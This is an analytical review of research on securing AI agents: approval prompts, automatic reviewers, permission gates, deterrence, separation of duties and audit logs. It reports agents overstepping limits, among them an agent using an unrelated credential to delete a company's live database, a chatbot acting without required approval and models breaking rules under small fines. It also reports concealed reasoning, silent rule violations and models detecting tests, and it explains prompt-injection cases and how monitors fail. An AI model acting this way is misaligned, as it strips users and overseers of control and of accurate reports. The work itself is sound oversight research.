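Wang, Li and Tian (2026) argue in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that these systems can't leave people out. They reviewed 59 papers and 21 agent products as of April 2026. Fifteen of the products asked users to approve actions, and none used intent anchoring, the survey's term for automatic techniques that check actions against the user's request. Wang and colleagues treat this as evidence that inferring the user's intent isn't reliable enough for real use.

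That evidence is already out of date. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Anthropic's programming agent now starts in a mode where a model, instead of the user, reviews proposed actions and reads them along with the user's messages. The popularity of approval prompts was also never strong evidence that they work better, because companies can prefer them for being easy to build.

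The survey's other arguments are stronger. A request often omits information that only the user has, and no model can recover it by reasoning alone. An attacker who can fool an agent may also be able to fool the model that checks it. By contrast, a rule that an agent may read only files in one folder requires no interpretation. But the user has to think of that rule in advance, and it doesn't distinguish the files the current task requires from the others in the folder.

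In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) agree that users need control but want systems to rely less on interrupting them. They examined 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents. None of the proposals fully combined low user effort, formally defined rules and predictable enforcement. The commercial agents mostly offered a choice between frequent prompts and an automatic reviewer that users could hardly see or control.

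A system may infer a user's permission even when the user has chosen to state it. With the Claude chatbot set to "Needs approval", Michael and Roesner saw it create an email draft without asking. When they asked why, it replied that it had inferred permission from their prompt.

*Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) found that clearer statements of what an agent is authorized to do can help automatic checkers too. The checkers in two programming agents, Claude Code and Qwen Code, made errors on 31% to 80% of actions, depending on the product and the type of action. These rates are probably higher than in everyday use because the tasks came from a benchmark with deliberately ambiguous prompts.

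Asking people to write rules worked less well in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, the study in which 113 people supervised an agent through a simulated day. One group set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They blocked about 40% of the actions that went beyond the day's goals, compared with 60% for people who approved every action individually and 54% for people helped by an automatic reviewer. Not everyone in the rule-writing group was randomly assigned, which weakens the comparison a little.

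The rule writers postponed most of their decisions by choosing "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When prompted, they approved two thirds of the unnecessary actions. The automatic reviewer had correctly referred all seven of these actions to the user, so in that group people were responsible for allowing them.

Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. For example, most people in every group approved an unnecessary call to the airport to confirm a flight. They may have wanted the call, in which case they were giving a new authorization and the study's count of failures is too high.

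### What frequent approval requests cost

A user who sees many approval prompts has less time and attention for each one, a problem known as approval fatigue. Wang and colleagues note that a single programming task can trigger dozens of prompts. Many users respond by choosing "always allow", which gives the agent wider access, and few later withdraw it.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompts did not explain what the action would do. For example, a prompt might ask permission to run a setup script without showing the commands inside it.

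Better approval prompts take longer to read. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 proposed actions each, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the total amounts from some invoices. A planted instruction makes the agent copy the full invoices into a file called report.csv, which the agent then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look fine, so a reviewer can spot the problem only from the file's history.

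| What the prompt showed | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's instructions and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts with a summary of the consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The summary may have helped further, but the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. At these speeds, 100 prompts would take about 27 minutes with short descriptions and 55 minutes with summaries. Even with the summaries, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe actions. They might do worse at work, where unsafe requests are much rarer and it is easier to stop looking for them.

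Hossain and colleagues also built a monitor that tracks which files an agent used to create each new file. It can therefore apply rules that depend on a file's history, such as a ban on sending the auditor anything made from the full invoices. The monitor detected 89% of 120 violations. When it could block actions, one agent carried out 5% of the unsafe ones, down from 43%.

An authorization system could prompt users less often by learning from their past answers. However, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approvals may reflect "fatigue and delivery pressure, not preference". A system trained on such approvals could learn to allow actions that users would otherwise have refused.

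### Vague requests, wrong inferences and dishonest users

When the user is honest and the request is precise, these systems can supply the missing rule that let an agent overstep. The software can record whom the user asked the agent to contact, which distinguishes the mistaken email to the legal team from the right one.

A request like "Fix this bug" doesn't settle whether the agent may delete an old file or post a question online. A strict check against that request would block useful work, while a lenient one would allow much of what an agent might do unasked. Some requests may even authorize an attack. Wang and colleagues give the example of a user who tells an agent to "read the file and follow its instructions". If an attacker has planted instructions in the file, following them is arguably within the request.

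Even a precise request doesn't help if the system misinterprets it. IntentFlow needs information about which details of a call determine where data goes. When its developers used software to identify these details for other companies' tools, the software missed 26% of them, and IntentFlow would not have checked the missed details strictly.

Most of the tests also used planted instructions or scripted bad actions, so the results show little about how well the four systems would prevent agents from overstepping under ordinary pressure. That kind of overstepping was more common in the authorization benchmark.

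None of these systems can detect a dishonest purpose behind a clear request, such as a bribed clerk's instruction to cancel a particular bill. An intent certificate would cover that cancellation. IntentCap and IntentFlow would trace the bill number to the user, and MetaPermit would classify the request as clear and the action as necessary. Ma and colleagues explicitly assume that the user's request is benign, and Zhu and Wang define intent by what the user wrote because the user's state of mind is unobservable.

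Of the 21 proposals that Michael and Roesner reviewed, only one addressed malicious users. They give the example of a customer service agent, which serves people with conflicting goals and can't let each customer's wishes determine what that customer may do. The company's permissions have to set the outer limit, as they do with intent certificates. Those permissions can keep a customer out of someone else's account, but they can't stop the clerk from misusing access the company has granted.

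## Which human safeguards work on AI agents

When permissions can't stop a dishonest clerk, an employer can still punish the clerk, require a colleague's approval or read the logs. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) recommends that the US government extend such measures to the AI models it uses. It calls the risk from these models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from human staff. Even if the risks are alike, the safeguards may not work equally well, because deterrence, separation of duties and audit each depend on assumptions about people that may not hold for software.

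### What deterrence needs

In the standard economic account, a threat deters someone when:

chance of being caught × penalty > gain from the act

A nurse who snoops in patient records will still be the same person when the hospital reads the log, and she fears losing her job.

An agent may have no lasting identity, which can make it hard to penalize. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a user whose agent starts 17 copies of itself and calls on other companies' agents to speed up a slow internet connection. Three months later, the FBI arrives because one of the agents used a defense contractor's network without permission. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can tell which one was responsible. People find it hard to escape a penalty in this way because they can't easily change their bodies or their relationships. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025)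 calls this "identity friction".

It is also unclear how a fine or a prison sentence could deter AI agents, since, as Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* points out, they don't value money or freedom by default. Developers could try to make agents value these things, but Kolt warns that an agent that valued its own money might put itself ahead of its user, and one that valued its freedom might resist being shut down.

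### Agents that face penalties

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested whether penalties affect agents. Twelve models each acted as a company's purchasing assistant and chose a toner supplier. Their instructions included a state regulation that required certified suppliers for purchases over $1,000. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800.

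With no mention of a penalty, ten of the twelve models followed the rule in every trial. When the researchers added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, compliance fell in seven models, including from 100% to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 100% to 48% for Gemma 4. Each figure comes from at most 25 trials, so some of the smaller drops could be due to chance. When the audit was likely and the fine was $7,200, Gemini 3 Flash again complied in every trial.

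People sometimes react to small fines in the same way. Okamoto and colleagues cite a study of daycare centers where parents picked up their children late more often after the centers introduced a fine, apparently because the parents treated the fine as a price.

The purchasing assistant was probably weighing the fine as a cost to the company, since its instructions were to be cost-conscious. These results don't show that it feared punishment, because it would not have paid the fine itself. A penalty on a company can therefore influence its agents, but a small one may make them behave worse.

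*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) tested punishing AI agents directly, in a simulated town where ten agents, all running the same Grok model, could work, vote, steal and attack each other. An agent proven to have committed a crime lost influence, which determined its pay. In the main test of punishment, the median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour.

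This is weaker evidence against deterrence than it seems. One agent, whose profile told it to "manufacture productive conflict", received 54 of the 57 sanctions. The penalties were also too small. By the researchers' rough calculation, an act of intimidation gained 80 points of influence and a proven report cost 210, but the agents reported only about a third of crimes. Even if every report led to a sanction, the expected cost was:

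0.33 × 210 = 69 points

Crime still left the agents better off, so a perfectly rational agent might also have continued. Blocking the acts worked much better. When the software blocked every crime, all 124 of the agents' attempts in eight runs failed. The researchers designed the blocking system themselves, but this result follows directly from how it works.

Other simulations give conflicting results on whether punishment affects agents. In *Law in Silico* (2025), harsher perceived punishments lowered the rate of simulated crime. But the model was simulating members of a society, so it may only have been predicting how people would behave. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) examined a game in which players contribute to a common pot. When players could punish each other, people's final contributions rose by about twelve tokens, while the agents' fell slightly.

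### Training, access and liability

Developers can change an agent's behaviour directly through training. After Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of a UK government hacking test, researchers replayed the incident with newer Claude models. The newer models began the attack in 0% to 13% of runs, compared with 83% for the original, according to Hyland-Wood and colleagues. Training can change every future copy of a model, whereas dismissing one employee only warns the others. But developers can only correct faults they discover, and a fault may stay hidden if the model detects that it is being tested.

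Withdrawing access also works without relying on fear of punishment, because an agent with no valid password can't use the account, whatever its goals are. The company also has to cut off all the agent's copies and helpers, and avoid replacing it with the same model under a new name.

Companies can also limit an agent's access to what its task needs, as intent certificates do. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) explains that employers settled for role-based permissions because nobody could reset a person's access for every task, whereas software can do so for an agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends this approach, along with new authorization for anything outside the task.

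The third replacement is pressure on the people and firms that deploy agents. They can be sued, and they can take precautions. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance each year of destroying customer data worth $500,000, and secure backups that would prevent the loss cost $6,000 a year. The expected loss is:

0.02 × $500,000 = $10,000

A company that must pay for the whole $500,000 loss saves money by buying the backups. But a company with only $200,000 in assets can't pay more than that, so its expected cost is $4,000, and it has no financial reason to buy them. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* suggests requiring agents to have insurance or money set aside for damages. An insurer that had to cover the full loss would have a reason to insist on backups.

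Arbel and colleagues think liability for people and firms will not be enough, because nobody can supervise every decision an agent makes. They propose companies that people own but AI agents run. The agents would need the company's money and computing power to achieve their goals, so they would have a reason to avoid lawsuits. This arrangement might restore deterrence, but it could also create the conflicts of interest that Kolt warns about. The proposal also seems premature for agents that overstep while trying to finish a user's task, since their developers can retrain them and their users can restrict their access.

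It is still unclear who would have to pay for harm caused by an AI agent. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules, but that experts say US law may not cover rogue agents. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) finds gaps in liability, especially for the companies that develop the models. A German court was stricter in June 2026, when it held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users can check the answers themselves, according to *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026).

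### A second party that can't be persuaded

Separation of duties requires independent parties. A clerk who wants a colleague to approve a false payment must either deceive the colleague or risk proposing a crime. Two AI agents may have the same instructions and the same weaknesses, and one may approve whatever the other requests.

In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) avoided this problem by using a fixed program as the approver. In this system, a planner proposes an action, a gate checks it against 17 rules, an executor carries out approved actions, and an auditor reviews the log. The agent can't alter the gate, the rules or the log.

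An approval covers only the exact file contents that the gate checked, and it can be used only once. In an early version of the system, an agent could get approval for a harmless file, replace it with a harmful one and run that. Rechecking the file before running it let the system block 90% of such tampering, up from 61%.

Jing tested the system on 313 cases, including 54 normal tasks and 117 disguised attacks that could actually run.

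| Setup | Disguised attacks allowed | Normal tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 98.3% | 0% |
| Gate that checks the text of commands | 43.6% | 0% |
| All four roles | 30.8% | 0% |
| All four roles and a sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The last improvement came from the sandbox, which limits where the agent can write files, not from separating the roles. The sandbox also caused all the lost work. It blocked six of the 54 normal tasks, partly because it did not allow work in a temporary folder that the gate allowed. Matching the two sets of rules might recover some of these tasks. With so few tasks, the true rate of blocked tasks could be anywhere from about 5% to 22%.

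The 7.7% comes from a simulation of the sandbox. When Jing ran 66 suitable attacks against the real sandbox, five succeeded (7.6%), but they were not the ones the simulation had predicted. One deleted a file on a different disk, which the sandbox did not protect.

Language models were bad at deciding which actions to allow. Jing told three models to require approval for anything dangerous, and they allowed 90% to 100% of the disguised attacks. These figures include attacks for which the model requested confirmation, on the assumption that the agent would approve its own request. Fewer attacks would have succeeded if a careful person had answered those requests.

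A fixed gate is independent because an agent can't persuade it. But the gate can only apply the rules it has, so it would still approve a cancellation that a clerk was bribed to make.

### Why copies share errors

A company could use a second model to judge cases that fixed rules can't. But if the second model is a copy of the first, both have the same training and parameters, so a document that misleads one will often mislead the other.

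Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim:

shared error = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose each model accepts 10% of false claims. If their errors are independent, ρ is 0 and both models accept the same false claim 1% of the time. If they always make the same errors, ρ is 1 and both accept it 10% of the time, so the second model adds no protection.

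Using a reviewer model from a different developer helps less than one might expect. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models on true and false claims, reading the models' judgements from their internal activity. With one reading method, the correlation between models averaged 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, shared errors were slightly higher across families. The reviewer's accuracy can therefore matter more than its developer.

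Adding more models may not solve the problem either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that answered a test question wrongly chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to make more strongly correlated errors, so progress in AI may not make reviewers more independent.

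These studies tested answers to fixed questions, not reviews of agents' actions. A reviewer may be more useful if it has different evidence. For example, it could check a cancelled bill against the customer's file instead of rereading the agent's explanation.

### Teams in which nobody takes responsibility

Dividing work among agents can create new problems. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one project manager and eight programmers, all running the same Claude model. One task was to build a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

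Teams of agents usually chose less safety than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's programs detected sepsis cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but 5 points or less for two weaker models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. Testing one agent is therefore not enough to predict how a team of its copies will behave.

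The researchers tried having agents review each other's work, using dedicated reviewers, fellow programmers or the manager. None of these reliably closed the gap, even when the reviewers had instructions to focus on safety. A group chat didn't reliably close it either.

Naming one programmer as safety lead worked better, although the results varied between models. The lead was responsible for the safety of the whole program and could change any part of it. The most reliable arrangement combined a lead with a written safety specification from the manager. This combination brought teams back to about the level of a single agent on the sepsis task, but only partly closed the gap for Opus 4.6 on the news task.

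The gap on the sepsis task seems to exist mainly because agents in teams kept to their own parts. They were less likely to test the finished program and less likely to fix missed cases when they noticed them. Once the researchers accounted for these differences, the average gap fell from 24 points to 4. The evidence for this explanation was weaker on the news task, and the study tested only Claude models.

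The safety lead partly conflicts with separation of duties, because an agent that can change everything can also do more damage. A company might let the lead inspect everything and stop a release, but let only the other agents make changes. Srinivasan and colleagues did not test that arrangement.

### What an audit has to record

Audits of human staff rely on people leaving enough evidence for a reviewer to judge what they did, and on there being time to respond. Agents can leave better evidence, because software can record the user's request as well as each action.

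| What the log contains | What the reviewer can judge |
|---|---|
| The action: an agent cancelled bill 4471 | Whether the permissions allowed it |
| The request: cancel the duplicate bill for 12 Elm Street | Whether the agent did what the user asked |
| The delegating person: the clerk who made the request | Whose purpose to investigate |

If bill 4471 belongs to a different address, the agent made a mistake or overstepped. If the address is right but the customer's file shows no duplicate, the reviewer should question the clerk. When one agent passes work to another, the log must keep the original request and the clerk's name. Otherwise, the reviewer may find only a chain of agents instructing each other.

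The log also has to be complete. Jing found that when two programs wrote to the log at once, it silently lost 10% of the entries, and with eight programs it lost 31%. Making the programs take turns fixed this, but each entry then took about 4.5 times as long to write.

Someone independent should control the log. In one version of the simulated town, Hyland-Wood and colleagues let a dishonest organization keep the only record. It deleted its own agents' crimes from the record, so all 42 complaints against them failed, while all 55 of its false accusations succeeded. Recording alone didn't prevent crime. Signing every action left the town about as unstable as before until the software used the record to block or punish actions.

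Investigators can also rerun an agent in the same situation, which they can't do with an employee. They need many runs because the models in Jing's study gave the same answer in all five attempts in only 49% to 71% of cases, even with the setting meant to minimize variation.

### Volume, speed and stated reasons

Suppose a company's agents take 200,000 actions a day. Reviewing 1% of them at one minute each would take 33 hours, a full day's work for about four people, and each bad action would still have a 99% chance of going unreviewed. A model could review the rest, but it might make the same errors as the agents.

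Human review may also come too late to prevent harm. In April 2026, a programming agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, ran into a problem with a password or similar credential. It found another credential in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume that held the company's live database, according to Brinsa's *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (2026). A log can help explain such a deletion, but it can't restore the data. A company needs to check hard-to-reverse actions beforehand or delay their effect, for example by keeping deleted files for 30 days.

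An agent's stated reasons can help a reviewer decide where to look. Okamoto and colleagues examined 6,743 cases in which the purchasing assistant broke the rule, and it mentioned the rule in 96% of them. But most of these cases involved pressure from a manager, a user or other outside signals. In the basic tests without such pressure, each model failed to mention the rule in between 7% and 27% of its violations. Two of the most compliant models had the highest overall rates of silent violations, so a company can't assume an agent that rarely breaks rules will be open about it when it does.

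An agent may mention a rule without giving its real reason for acting. Okamoto and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which GPT-4 made an illegal insider trade and hid its reasoning from its manager. Reviewers should therefore check an agent's explanation against the request and the log.

The table covers the main safeguards in all the cases so far. "Fully" means that a safeguard can do the same job for agents as for people, even if that job is limited.

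| Safeguard | What it relies on | Carries over? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions and prompt withdrawal of access | Knowing what access the work requires | Fully | Blocking crimes stopped all 124 attempts in a simulated town (Hyland-Wood and colleagues) |
| History-dependent rules | A record of earlier events | Fully | A monitor that tracked where files came from detected 89% of violations (Hossain and colleagues) |
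| Limits on trading, cards and spending | Harm that grows with the number or value of actions | Fully | Limits don't depend on motive, and Knight Capital's software needed one |
| Comparing an action with the assigned task | A clear, honest request | Fully, and often more easily than for people | IntentFlow rejected all 50 wrong values from trusted sources in a synthetic test |
| Terms, policies and instructions | Willingness to comply | Partly | Ten of twelve models always obeyed a firm rule, but a small fine weakened compliance in several (Okamoto and colleagues) |
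| Vetting before access | Behaviour that stays the same after the test | Partly | Some models suspect that they are being tested (Anthropic) |
| Punishment, warnings and the threat of audits | A lasting identity, something to lose and fear | Not | Sanctioned agents soon offended again, though the penalties were weak (Hyland-Wood and colleagues) |
| Separation of duties | Independent parties | Partly | Separate roles with a fixed gate cut successful attacks from 98.3% to 30.8% (Jing), but models share errors (Gorbett and colleagues) |
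| Approval by a person | Attention and an honest approver | Partly | People approved 24% of unsafe actions even with the clearest prompts (Hossain and colleagues) |
| Job rotation and mandatory leave | A replacement with no reason to hide the scheme | Partly, if the replacement is not a copy | No direct test |
| Tips from colleagues and customers | Witnesses who notice and report | Partly | Agents reported about a third of simulated crimes (Hyland-Wood and colleagues), and agents in teams often let problems pass (Srinivasan and colleagues) |
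| Logs and audits | Complete records and time to respond | Partly | Logs can include the request, but one lost up to 31% of entries under load (Jing) |
| Emergency override with a stated reason | Reluctance to give a false reason | Partly | Agents usually mentioned the rule they broke, but not always (Okamoto and colleagues) |
| Legal duties, including loyalty | Someone who can pay or face punishment | Partly, through the people and firms responsible | A US appeals court treated a shopping agent as a tool, not a person |
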